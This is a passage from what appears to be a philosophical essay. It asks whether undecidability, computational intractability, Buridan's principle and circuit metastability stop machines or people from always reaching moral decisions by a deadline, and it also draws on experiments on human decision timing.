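For an agent with deadlines, this is a small loss. A machine with a step counter can run any program, including E, and loses only the answers that take longer than its limit. The drone could not have used an answer that arrived after the missile. The loss would matter if a moral agent had to be able to carry out every procedure that eventually ends, however long it takes, but no human being could meet that requirement.

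### The objection from finite memory

A more basic objection is that Turing's theorem, taken strictly, doesn't apply to real machines, because their memory is finite. A Turing machine has an endless tape, but a drone's computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, then after that many steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. A larger computer could detect the repetition, so the halting of any real computer is decidable.

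The objection is correct but of little practical use. A million bits is a tiny memory by current standards, yet it allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 301,000 digits. Melo and colleagues accept that real computers are decidable in theory, and recommend designing systems with around 2^80 states instead. Even that many would take a computer checking a billion states a second about 38 million years, although a million such computers could do it in 38 years.

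Gumbau Mezquita argues against them that restricting attention to finite machines doesn't produce a universal checker. Exhaustive search can settle whether one finite system is safe, but in the worst case it takes impractically long. And a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can tell, for every safety property someone might write down, whether it holds in all finite systems.

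But again, no one needs a universal checker to prove that a particular drone always stops. For the drone with the counter, the proof uses only the facts that the counter goes up with each step and that deliberation ends when the counter reaches 20,000. The proof takes a few lines, however much memory the drone has. Going through the states one at a time is impractical for almost every real machine, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to build in a structure that makes a short proof possible.

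### Foreseeing one's own decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) models a "decider", whether a person or a machine, as a Turing machine that takes a yes-or-no question and answers yes, answers no, or never answers. A small extension of Turing's proof of the halting theorem shows that no general method can predict how every decider will answer every question, or even whether it will answer. Since deciders may themselves be universal machines that can simulate others, this limit also applies to their predictions about themselves.

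Lloyd then adds a time limit. A decider that hasn't answered after T steps counts as having answered no, just as a dog that hasn't decided to flee in time has to fight. Its answer is now computable, because anyone can run it for T steps and see the answer. But no general method can always get the answer within T steps. If one could, someone could use it to build a decider that also finishes in time and does the opposite of what the method predicts for it, just as D does the opposite of what H predicts. So any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free, since they usually can't know what they will choose until they have worked through the decision.

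Treating silence as "no" hides the difference between a decision and a default action. The dog that is still hesitating when the fight starts hasn't decided to fight. But the same result applies to a decider that does settle the matter by the deadline. It always decides, and knows that it will, yet it cannot in general predict what it will decide.

Passamonti objects that nobody can know whether the drone will reach a decision until it does. Lloyd considers this kind of uncertainty a normal part of deciding, for people as much as for machines. It is also only a general limit, and particular decisions can be easy to foresee. Lloyd used to study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew which dish he would order.

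The relevance of this to freedom is disputed. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, argue that it explains why people seem free, not whether they are. They imagine a computer, locked in a safe, that simulates a cook to predict what he will make for breakfast. If a correct prediction threatens his freedom, it does so whether the computer finishes before breakfast or after, so the speed of the prediction can't matter. The decision condition doesn't depend on who is right, because the cook decides what to make in either case.

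### Whether the limits apply to human minds

Lloyd's results cover people if the laws of physics can be simulated on a computer, as he thinks the known laws can, because a program could then in principle reproduce a brain's decisions. In that case, no general method can tell, for every possible person and every question, whether the person will reach a decision. This does not show that any particular person, or the drone, will never reach one. If the lack of such a method disqualified machines from moral agency, it would disqualify people too.

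The repaired argument also applies to people in principle. A person with a pencil, enough paper and unlimited patience can carry out any program by hand. Someone who insisted on finishing every calculation before acting would never act if one of them never ended. People escape this because they get hungry, fall asleep, lose interest or notice the time. These interruptions act as rough cut-offs, although they can end deliberation without producing a decision.

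Even if human minds are not computable, it wouldn't follow that people always reach decisions. Lloyd mentions the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the halting problem does not limit human beings and that quantum effects, perhaps involving gravity, are essential to consciousness. Lloyd disagrees, citing Max Tegmark's calculation that large-scale quantum effects of the kind required would not survive in the brain. But being able to tell whether any given program halts means being able to answer a certain kind of mathematical question. A person could do that and still be unable to choose between two job offers.

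## Moral questions whose right answer cannot be computed in time

A machine may be able to decide a moral question even if no algorithm can find the right answer, because it can guess, just as someone with two job offers and a deadline can take one on a hunch. A designer can always keep a machine from searching forever for a solution, as Passamonti worries it might, by letting it make mistakes.

### Exchanging silence for mistakes

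Suppose a machine M answers yes-or-no questions and is never wrong, but runs forever on some of them. A designer can add a cut-off so that it always answers. The new machine runs M for up to a million steps, gives M's answer if there is one, and otherwise answers "no". It is wrong whenever the right answer is "yes" and M hasn't found it by then. A longer limit removes some of these mistakes, but if the problem is undecidable, no limit removes all of them. There must be infinitely many, since the designer could correct any finite number with a stored list, which would make the problem decidable.

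The machine with the cut-off always decides, provided that it acts on its answers. So a being can always reach a decision without always reaching the correct one, and undecidability only prevents an algorithm from deciding correctly in every case.

### The engineer in custody

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, constructed a moral question of this kind from a series of trolley cases that are as hard for people as for robots. In the most familiar, a runaway trolley is heading for some children, and a bystander can save them only by diverting it towards some workmen. Neither choice is clearly right. In the next, a villain is about to send a trolley towards the workmen and the bystander can stop her only by shooting her, but she is about to change her mind. In another version she does pull the lever,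 but the switch has rusted and won't move. Here not shooting is the right choice, but the bystander has no way of knowing that.

Their last case removes these difficulties. The villain, an engineer who now claims to have reformed, has written the software for a new automatic switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction that sends a trolley onto a track where people are working, but only after a particular sequence of signals. She hands over the complete code. A robot must release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it isn't. One choice is right, the code contains all the information needed to identify it, and nothing depends on chance. Yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she might have written.

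The proof is a reduction, which means that it shows how a robot that always chose correctly could be used to solve the halting problem. Take any program B and any input y. To find out whether B halts on y, write switch software that does the following:

1. Receive a sequence of n signals.
2. Run the first n steps of B on y.
3. If B has halted by then, send the trolley onto the closed track. Otherwise, leave the switch alone and stop.

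This software is dangerous if B halts on y and safe if it doesn't. The robot's choice to detain or release the engineer would therefore reveal whether B halts, which no algorithm can determine in every case. If B were the five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, the software would work perfectly on every shorter sequence of signals and divert the trolley on every sequence of at least that length.

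In a further variant, the engineer also promises that the number of steps her software takes grows only in proportion to the number of signals, so it can never get stuck in a loop. The halting problem still arises, because the software above meets this condition, since running n steps of B takes time roughly proportional to n. The robot can test any single sequence quickly, but there are infinitely many sequences, and no algorithm can always tell whether one of them triggers the diversion.

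A robot could test the sequences one after another. If the software is dangerous, the robot eventually finds a trigger and rightly keeps the engineer in custody. If it is safe, the search never ends and the innocent engineer is never released. Englert and colleagues conclude that any robot must sometimes fail to decide, sometimes decide wrongly, or both. Their scenario sets no time limit on custody. If the robot released anyone whose software had shown no fault within, say, a year, it would always decide but would free some saboteurs. A robot that detained everyone would also always decide, but, like the endless search, it would never release an innocent engineer.

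A choice forced by a time limit can still be a moral decision. If a robot releases the engineer after a year because nobody should stay in custody without evidence, it is acting on a moral reason, even though it doesn't know whether her software is safe.

### How much the engineer's case proves

Englert and colleagues also describe a version in which a person checks the code by hand. They deliberately make no claim about whether that person could always choose correctly, so their result doesn't show that people do better than machines.

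They also concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. "Rare" is hard to define here, because there are infinitely many possible programs and the share that are hard can depend on how programs are written as text. It is similarly unclear which circumstances to count in the reliable version of the decision condition. For a robot guard, the programs that engineers actually write seem more relevant than all possible programs.

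For real software, Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require makers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. A robot guard could apply the same rule by releasing the engineer if her proof is valid and detaining her otherwise. Checking a proof always ends, so this robot always decides, and it never releases a saboteur if the specification covers every danger. It must still wrongly detain some innocent engineers, because some safe programs have no such proof. If they all had one, a robot could decide every case by searching for a proof and a trigger at the same time, which is impossible. But an honest engineer can usually avoid being detained by writing software that is simple enough to prove safe.

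It is also doubtful that a robot that gets the engineer's case wrong has failed morally. Englert and colleagues define moral behaviour by whether the choice matches the facts about the software. By that definition, a guard who studies the code for a month, finds nothing and lets the engineer go has acted wrongly if the code contained a trigger that nobody could have found. Most people would call this a reasonable mistake. The moral principle is easy to state and apply, but the robot can't always work out the facts about the program.

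### When the answer exists but takes too long

A real switch accepts signals only up to some maximum length. The problem is therefore decidable, because a robot could in principle test every signal. If every signal consists of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 of them. A robot that tested a billion a second would need about 585 years, so the engineer would die in custody before it finished.

Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is intractable if every algorithm that solves it needs more steps than that, for example 2^n.

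Suppose a rescue robot at a flooded house can cut the power, throw a rope, inflate a raft and radio for help. It can do any number of these things, each at most once, and the order may matter. There are 4 plans with one action, 4 × 3 = 12 with two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three, and 24 with all four, or 64 in total. With ten possible actions there are 9,864,100 plans, which a fast computer could compare in a moment. With twenty there are about 6.6 × 10^18, and comparing them at a billion a second would take about 210 years, or more than 4,000 years with twenty-one actions.

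The robot needs to compare all the plans only if actions affect one another without any useful pattern. If the value of a plan were the sum of the values of its actions, the robot could consider each action once. Tractability is also only a rough guide to what is practical. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as tractable but is too slow for almost any input, and an exponential algorithm may be fast enough for four actions.

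### Consequences, rules and virtues

Stenseke uses results like these for three families of ethical theory to conclude that perfect moral machines are impossible. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Even if an agent could instantly learn the value of any plan, it would still have to compare the plans, as the rescue robot does. In reality it must also work out what causes what. One common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. Calculating probabilities in these networks, even approximately, is NP-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If an agent can see only part of its surroundings and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

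Deontological theories judge actions by duties and rules. Following a rule of the form "if X, do Y" takes almost no time, but the agent has to recognise X, and someone has to have established that Y is right whenever X occurs. Some theories require rules that everyone could accept or benefit from, and finding such rules can involve solving problems in game theory. For example, an agent might look among the sets of strategies that nobody has a reason to abandon alone for one that gives the greatest total benefit, which is an NP-hard problem.

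Virtue ethics emphasises character, which people develop through experience, so Stenseke treats virtue ethics as a problem of learning. No learning method does well on every task. Averaged over all possible histories of sun and rain, for instance, every method of predicting tomorrow's weather from past days does equally well. A learner has to assume that some patterns are more likely than others, and Stenseke thinks the main difficulty for moral learning is justifying such assumptions. Even when a good rule exists, finding it can be intractable.

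Even checking a finished plan can be hard. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) proves how hard this is for several moral principles. For the paper's version of deontology, a program only has to check that no action in the plan is labelled "bad", so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length. The paper's do-no-harm principle permits a plan only if any harm at the end would still have occurred whichever combination of its actions the agent had left out. A plan with thirty actions has more than a billion such combinations, and probably no method is fast in every case. Checking a plan against utilitarianism seems to be harder still, because the program must establish that no other plan leads to a better result.

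These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers formalise a theory. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found consequentialism and deontology equally complex. Lindner and colleagues find deontology easy partly because they start with each action already labelled as good, bad or neutral, and that labelling may be the hardest part.

Stenseke's results also rest on several assumptions. He assumes that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are slow to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. He also treats moral problems as precisely defined, and mostly considers exact solutions in the worst case. Real problems may be small or have structure that makes them easier, and Stenseke notes that machine learning often works much better in practice than theory can explain. The results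 therefore rule out a machine that always finds the best answer quickly, but they don't show how often a machine will fail on the problems it meets in practice.

### Agency or only accuracy

A machine that can't find the best answer can still make a decision. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius tested three simple programs on ten made-up situations whose possible actions had consequences worth between −40 and 40. A thorough program tried every action and then compared all the results each time it had to choose. A quick program took any action known to have a good result. A rule-making program explored like the thorough one, but stored the best action as a rule for next time. The rule-making program ended up with the same best results as the thorough one, using only a twentieth of the computation. The quick program was also much faster than the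 thorough one, but its results were only good enough.

However, the quick program's published steps include no instruction for when it has tried every action and all the results were bad, so it would stop without choosing. This problem is unrelated to intractability, and a rule to take the least bad option would fix it.

Kanwal and colleagues measure the loss from limited computation as "moral regret", the difference in value between what an agent does and what an ideal agent with unlimited resources would do. In their example, an online platform can sanction only two extremists, or also the user who connects them to more moderate people. A program that looks two steps ahead sanctions all three. One that looks ten steps ahead predicts that resentment will build up and sanctions only the extremists, which is better in the long run. The two-step program still reaches a decision, but it incurs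 moral regret because the decision is a bad one.

Accuracy could still matter for moral agency. Himma requires a moral agent to know right from wrong, which includes being able to apply principles to clear cases, and a being that got almost everything wrong would fail this condition. But neither undecidability nor intractability implies that machines get clear cases wrong, because the engineer's software is a hard case by design and complexity results describe the worst cases of a problem.

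Stenseke suggests that limits on computation could help people judge whether an agent that behaved badly was at fault. If the agent could not have computed the right answer in time, it may have an excuse for getting it wrong, but this is no reason to deny that it is a moral agent.

Some theories also make it easy to find an acceptable action even when judging plans is hard. Under the do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues, doing nothing is always permissible, so an agent can choose to do nothing without checking any other plan. Under utilitarianism, an agent can't safely default to inaction, because doing nothing may be much worse than the best alternative.

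### Whether people do any better

A human rescuer with twenty possible actions has as many plans to choose from as a robot does, and can't compare them all either. People manage with shortcuts, such as rules of thumb and habits. Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories as shortcuts too. Rules save effort by removing options from consideration, and virtues are trained dispositions that let someone respond at once without working out the consequences. If people can use shortcuts and still be moral agents, machines should be able to as well.

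This reply doesn't depend on human thought being computation. Stenseke stresses that applying his results to human morality is speculative, because nobody knows how far the mind works like a computer. But anyone who uses these results against machines alone would have to show that people reliably find the right answers where computers can't. Englert and colleagues don't claim this, even for the guard who checks the code by hand.

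Limited computation can lead to better behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two perfectly rational players know exactly how many rounds they will play, they will betray each other in the last round, so they will also do it in the round before, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a 1985 proof by Neyman that steady cooperation can be a stable outcome if the players have too little memory to count the rounds.

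## Why no physical agent can guarantee a decision by a deadline

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no physical object, whether a person or a machine, can be certain of choosing between distinct actions by a deadline when the choice is based on something that varies continuously. A drone faces such a choice when its action depends on the distance between a target and the nearest civilian. If the drone has a step counter, its designers can prove in a few lines that it always stops deliberating, but the proof treats the drone as a program that works on exact symbols rather than as a physical object.

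### Buridan's ass

In an old puzzle, a hungry ass stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either, so it goes to neither and starves. The puzzle is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although al-Ghazali had earlier described a man between two equally tempting dates. Most philosophers think it would be rational for the ass to go to either bale, but that doesn't guarantee that it will go to one before it starves.

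In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) turned the puzzle into a short proof. One bale is at position 0 and the other is at position 1. The ass starts at position x, and Aₜ(x) is its position t seconds later.

1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1 for every t.
2. The ass obeys the laws of physics, so a tiny change in its starting point makes only a tiny change in where it is at time t. In mathematical terms, Aₜ(x) is a continuous function of x.
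3. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So there is a starting point from which the ass is at position 1/2 after t seconds.
4. By continuity again, an ass that starts close enough to that point is also still between the bales. So there is a whole range of such starting points.

The proof works for any deadline t, including one long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport's general conclusion, which he calls Buridan's principle, is that a discrete choice based on a continuous input cannot be guaranteed within a bounded time.

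The proof doesn't establish how wide the range is, but a simple model shows how it might shrink over time. Suppose the ass moves away from the midpoint at a speed proportional to its distance from the midpoint, so that this distance grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) every τ seconds. If it starts at distance d, measured as a fraction of the gap between the bales, it reaches a bale after τ ln(1/2d) seconds. If τ is one minute, an ass that starts a tenth of the gap from the midpoint arrives in under two minutes, and one that starts a millionth of the gap away takes about 13. The starting points from which the ass has not reached a bale by time t form a range of width e^(−t/τ). In this model, an ass that starts anywhere except the exact midpoint eventually eats, but no time limit is long enough for all of those starting points.

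### The railway crossing

Lamport's modern example is a driver who stops at the stop sign of an unguarded railway crossing and sets off when it seems safe. The train reaches the crossing at time 0. At that moment, the car is on the far side if it reached the sign long before, and still on the near side if it has yet to reach the sign. The car's position at time 0 is a continuous function of when it reaches the sign, so for some arrival time in between, the car is in the middle of the track when the train comes. Because the track has width, a range of arrival times leaves the car somewhere on it.

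A driver could also end up on the track by misjudging the train's speed, but the proof applies equally to a cautious driver who decides to cross only when there is plenty of time. This driver ends up on the track because he hesitates. He sets off, brakes, changes his mind and accelerates again. Lamport points out that a cautious driver has this trouble only when there is time to cross but not so much that waiting would be silly. Crossing and waiting are therefore both safe, and the driver dies because he does not settle on either. In the case of the engineer in custody, by contrast, only one choice was right.

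A crossing gate doesn't rule out a collision, because it could come down on the roof of a hesitating car and slow the car enough for the train to hit it. Lamport doesn't know whether such accidents happen once in an eon or once a year, because investigators are unlikely to identify a cause they have never considered. In his notes on *Buridan's Principle*, he suspects that some people drive into telephone poles because they can't decide in time which side to pass, but he offers no data.

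### Attempts to escape

People who hear the argument usually suggest a rule for the undecided, such as "if you can't tell whether it's safe, stay where you are". The driver then has to decide whether he can tell. At some arrival times he is clearly sure and at others he is clearly unsure, and somewhere between them he hesitates over whether the rule applies. Lamport mentions a 2008 newspaper article that proposed settling very close elections by coin toss to avoid lawsuits over the exact count, but the loser could then sue over whether the count was close enough for a toss.

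Random noise doesn't guarantee a decision by a deadline. It does make indecision hard to cause deliberately, as when tiny vibrations knock a ball off a knife edge that someone is trying to balance it on. Lamport accepts that noise makes it practically impossible to starve Buridan's ass on purpose, but it could still starve by accident. If the ball lands at a random place, vibrations are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. *On the Glitch Phenomenon* (Lamport and Palais 2017, written in 1976) treats noise as one more unpredictable input, which changes which circumstances lead to a long delay, but some still do. Even tossing a coin over every moral question can't quite guarantee a decision, because the coin can land on its edge.

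Choosing in advance works if the agent ignores its circumstances completely. Lamport and Palais exclude this case by assuming that different inputs can lead to different outcomes. A driver who never crosses railway lines never hesitates at one, but Lamport objects that nobody can live this way. A driver won't wait at a crossing for a train that is an hour away, or always pass to the right of a tree, even one at the right-hand edge of the road. An agent that fixed all its choices in advance would also not be responding to moral reasons, which Semler requires of a moral agent.

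The best way around this limit is to stop before choosing. Suppose a driver is heading for a tree in the middle of the road. At a constant speed, he must choose a side before he reaches it, and some approaches end in a crash. But he can also slow down more the more directly he is heading for the tree, and stop if necessary. His speed then varies smoothly with his line of approach, so continuity allows him to miss the tree every time. Stopping prevents the crash by removing the deadline, though, so once stopped he could, like the ass, take arbitrarily long to choose a side.

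This helps only where waiting is harmless, as it is for a drone that can hold its fire but not for one that has to stop the lorry full of explosives. Some agents can't stop at all. Lamport proves that an aeroplane that must fly past a stationary balloon will hit it from some starting positions, even though the pilot can climb, dive or turn by any amount. The proof assumes that a plane starting far enough to one side of the balloon, or far enough above or below it, passes it on that side.

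An agent can sometimes avoid a discrete choice. Someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can have half of each, but a guard must either release a prisoner or keep holding them.

### The same fault in computer circuits

Computer engineers know this problem well. A computer can store a bit in a flip-flop, a circuit with two stable states, such as 0 volts for a "0" and 5 volts for a "1". Between the two is a balance point, which Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares to the top of a bump on a mini-golf course. A ball nearly always rolls down one side or the other, but it can rest near the top for a while. If an outside signal changes just as the flip-flop reads it, the flip-flop can hover near the balance point, which engineers call metastability. Some connected circuits may then read a "0" while others read a "1", with unpredictable results. As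 at the railway crossing, either answer would have been fine, since it hardly matters whether a computer responds to a device after this instruction or the next.

For years many engineers did not believe that a flip-flop, a circuit with two stable states, could hover between them. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4, The Synchronizer "Glitch" Problem* (1974), a report from Washington University's Computer Systems Laboratory, recounts that journals rejected early papers on the problem and that one editor printed a short note while "quite sure" that the problem did not exist. The laboratory photographed flip-flops hovering in this way. Its engineers also tried to remove the fault with extra circuitry, which often hid it but never eliminated it. Participants at a 1972 workshop agreed that nobody can build a completely reliable synchronizer that works within a prescribed time. They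 also heard evidence that the fault had troubled several commercial computers and the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Some of the disbelief arose because a flip-flop has only two stable states, so continuity seemed irrelevant to it. Lamport and Palais reply that this limits where the circuit can settle, not how long it takes to settle.

Near the balance point, the voltage moves away exponentially, just as the ass does in the simple model. According to Ginosar, the chance that a metastable circuit is still undecided after time t is therefore e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant that depends on the circuit. The chance falls to about one in 22,000 after 10τ, about two in a billion after 20τ, and about four in a billion billion after 40τ, but it never reaches zero.

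Engineers therefore make the circuit wait before anything else uses its output. In one of Ginosar's examples, τ is ten trillionths of a second and the flip-flop becomes metastable two million times a second. If the circuit waits for one tick of a clock that ticks a billion times a second, which is 100τ, failures are about 4 × 10^29 years apart on average. In a second example, low voltage and high temperature make τ ten times as long, and the input changes much less often. The circuit then fails every minute or two if it waits one tick, about once a month if it waits two, and about once in a thousand years if it waits three.

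These figures assume that inputs arrive at random times. Lamport notes that a test circuit designed to find the balance point can make a device hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond. So an opponent who could control a machine's inputs precisely might delay it far more often than chance would.

*Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (Bund, Lenzen and Medina, 2026) states that no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect metastability with certainty. Detection can't be guaranteed because a detector also has to make a discrete choice. The paper instead presents a code that limits how far the uncertainty spreads. In ordinary binary, if one unresolved bit leaves a number as either 26 or 27, adding 37 to it can give anything from 0 to 127. With the paper's code, adding 37 to a number that is either 25 or 26 gives either 62 or 63, so the result is still unresolved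 but the uncertainty hasn't grown.

### Whether the result depends on continuity

Quantum measurement may not avoid the problem either, even though measuring an electron's spin gives only "up" or "down". Lamport considers a device that deflects an electron into one of two detectors according to its spin. To get an answer by a deadline, the experimenter has to confine the electron to a limited region at the start. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, there is then no upper limit on how fast it might be moving, and its path may bend so little that it passes between the detectors. Lamport admits that he has no general argument that every quantum device would fail, so this is probably the weakest part of his case.

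Giving up continuity may not help. In *A new explanation of the glitch phenomenon*, Anderson and Gouda (1991) modelled circuits without a common clock as moving in discrete steps. They proved that, "under very mild restrictions", such circuits still can't include an arbiter (a device that decides between competing signals) that is free of the fault. Their result concerns circuits, so applying it to people would require showing that brains meet the same restrictions.

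### Whether people decide in a continuous way

The philosopher Daniel Coren extended the argument to people in 2022. He argues that walking, driving, listening and answering interview questions all require discrete choices from continuous inputs in a limited time. The proof's only other requirement is that the chooser is a continuous mechanism, so he concludes that people are provably, in the mathematical sense, "never necessarily decisive". He doesn't say how often people fail to decide in time, which could be once in a thousand decisions or once in a trillion. He also thinks the result affects whom we can blame for omissions.

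Whether the proof applies to people depends partly on whether their input varies continuously. Lamport explains that most steps inside a computer avoid the problem because each stored bit has a voltage in one of two well-separated ranges. The problem arises when the computer takes input from the outside world. People take in such input all the time, and moral choices often depend on continuous quantities, such as how far a child has drifted from the bank. A friend's confidence that Maria ought to know about her brother's illness can also vary by degrees, even though the choice of whether to tell her doesn't seem to.

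Some evidence suggests that the human mechanism is continuous too. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) had volunteers reach for a target that sometimes jumped just before they moved. When it jumped by 45 degrees, their reaches shifted gradually from the old position to the new one as they had more time to adjust, and hurried reaches went between the two. When it jumped by 135 degrees, people seemed to switch abruptly, but a few reaches still went between. Haith and colleagues think this suggests a continuous change that was too quick to see. They also argue that reaching between the targets is a sensible way to postpone a choice, because people did it less often when a virtual barrier was in the way.

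Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, recorded hundreds of neurons while rats listened to clicks on their left and right and then turned to the side with more clicks. They modeled the state of the decision as a point moved by the clicks, the brain's own dynamics and random noise. At a moment that varied widely from trial to trial, the brain's own dynamics came to dominate, and later clicks no longer affected the choice. Such a rapid change is compatible with continuity, but the researchers chose smooth equations for their model, so a good fit can't prove that the brain is continuous.

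Coren's claim that human indecision is mathematically provable is a little too strong. It can be proved that any continuous mechanism is subject to indecision, and physics gives us good reason to think that a brain is such a mechanism. Even a nerve impulse, which either happens or doesn't, is a voltage that rises and falls smoothly. But no experiment could prove that a brain is continuous, as Lamport concedes, because every measurement has limited precision. Lamport and Palais conclude more cautiously that a continuous device must occasionally take far longer than usual to decide.

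Another doubt is about what counts as having decided. Lamport's proof is about where the ass is, so an ass that has settled on the left-hand bale but is still walking there counts as undecided. We can avoid this by applying the proof to the state of the brain instead. If even a slight lean towards one option counted as a decision, only a perfectly balanced person would be undecided. But the driver who moves his foot from brake to accelerator and back leans one way and then the other without settling what to do. If a decision has to be stable enough to withstand small disturbances, there is a gap between having decided on one option and having decided on the other, and a continuous mechanism can spend a long time in that gap.

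### What this means for the strict version

Buridan's principle implies that no physical being can meet the strict version of the decision condition if its choices depend on continuous quantities and it sometimes has a deadline. Passamonti's drone fails for this reason, and so does the human operator who he says would always decide. As the operator watches civilians walk towards the target, there is some distance between them and the target at which he would still be hesitating when the missile hit. If the strict version is true, there are no physical moral agents. Someone who thinks human decisions come from a non-physical mind could reject this conclusion, but would need some other reason to believe that such a mind always decides in time.

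The strict version has to cover evenly balanced cases, even though either choice would be acceptable in them, because the driver at the crossing is in such a case and dies when he fails to choose in time. A defender of the strict version could reasonably allow failures that are rare enough to ignore, but would then be defending the reliable version.

Buridan's principle applies to physical things that must respond to smoothly varying quantities in limited time. It is separate from Turing's theorem on the halting problem, which is about programs that work on exact symbols with unlimited time. A machine that could somehow solve the halting problem would still have to read its inputs, and could hang while doing so.

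For the same reason, a cut-off doesn't fully remove the problem. Suppose the drone with the step counter reaches its limit and checks whether its operator has sent a recall signal. If the signal arrives at almost exactly that moment, the circuit that reads it may hover between "yes" and "no". The designer can let the circuit settle for another 20τ, which leaves about two chances in a billion that a hovering circuit is still undecided. The woman at the pond who resolves to throw the lifebelt at the count of five can also falter at five. Lamport says that in a well-designed computer the remaining risk is much smaller than the risk of other kinds of failure, but he had no such figure for people.

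## How people decide under time pressure, and when they fail to

Passamonti says that a human operator in the drone's place would always reach a decision. Buridan's principle rules out any guarantee of this, but people might still fail so rarely that it hardly matters. Evidence about how often they fail comes from timed experiments, a disaster exercise, interviews with emergency commanders, and a few well-known patients.

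### Evidence that builds up to a bound

Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of the dots jitter at random, but some drift steadily to the left or right, and the viewer has to press a button to say which. The standard model of such quick choices goes back to the psychologist Roger Ratcliff's work, published in 1978. It assumes that the brain takes in evidence a little at a time and keeps a running total. The evidence is noisy, so some of it points the wrong way. The viewer answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound and "left" when it reaches a lower one.

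Let the bounds be at +a and −a, and let the total start at 0. The drift v is how far the evidence moves the total each second on average, and s is the strength of the noise. The mean time to reach a bound is

(a/v) tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is a function that roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when the input is large. The chance of reaching the correct bound is 1/(1 + e^(−2av/s²)). If a, v and s are all 1, a choice takes 0.76 seconds on average and is right 88% of the time. Moving the bounds out to 2 raises the accuracy to 98%, but the average choice then takes 1.9 seconds.

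The model also covers a viewer who has nothing to go on. If none of the dots drift, v is 0 and the mean time becomes a²/s², which is 1 second when a and s are both 1. Noise alone pushes the total to one bound or the other, so the viewer ends up picking a side at random. But some of these choices take far longer than average. Except at very short times, the share still unfinished after t seconds is close to

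(4/π) e^(−π²t/8)

This gives a 0.27% chance of still being undecided after five seconds and about six in a million after ten. Like the chance that a metastable circuit has not yet settled, it shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Clear evidence makes long delays much rarer. With a drift of 1, about one choice in 4,000 takes more than five seconds, compared with one in 375 with no drift.

The model works well for choices that volunteers make in a second or two and repeat hundreds of times. Applying it to an operator deciding whether to call off a strike is a big step, because his "evidence" would be whatever considerations came to mind. But the model predicts that people decide more slowly when the options are closely matched, and this seems to hold for moral questions too. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) cites research suggesting that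 response times often reflect how strongly someone prefers one answer, rather than whether they relied on intuition or reflection.

### Asking for less evidence as time runs out

Someone with fixed bounds demands the same amount of evidence however little time is left, so they will sometimes miss a deadline. If there is a penalty for being late, it is better to let the bounds move towards zero and meet at the deadline, so that the total has to hit one of them by then. But late choices then rest on very little evidence. For example, if v and s are both 1, a viewer who has to answer after a quarter of a second, based on whether the total is above or below zero, is right only 69% of the time.

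Falling bounds can make late decisions much rarer, but they can't rule them out. In the model, bounds that meet guarantee an answer only if the brain can instantly register which bound the total has hit. When the bounds are almost touching, registering which one was hit is itself a discrete choice based on a continuous quantity, so Buridan's principle applies to it.

It is also unclear how often people lower their bounds. *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues, 2015) compared fixed and falling bounds using data from people and monkeys. Overall the evidence favoured fixed bounds, although the result depended on the task and on details such as how much practice the subjects had. The tasks were simple choices about what was on a screen, and people may behave differently when a life is at stake.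 Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people automatically settle for less evidence as time passes. The woman at the pond who resolves to throw the lifebelt at the count of five is setting herself a cut-off that she might not otherwise have.

### Moral dilemmas against the clock

Most experiments on moral judgment under time pressure test Greene's dual-process model. If slower, controlled thinking has to override an automatic reaction against harming someone, people in a hurry should be less willing to approve of killing one person to save several.

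Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students ten dilemmas, such as whether it would be right to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. One group had at most eight seconds to answer, with a countdown on the screen, while the other had to think for three minutes before answering. In dilemmas like the lifeboat, where saving the others means using force against a victim, the hurried group answered "no" 52% of the time and the other group 31%. The time limit made no clear difference in the other dilemmas. In a second experiment, 80 more students were told to answer either quickly or carefully, without a fixed limit, and the results showed much the same pattern.

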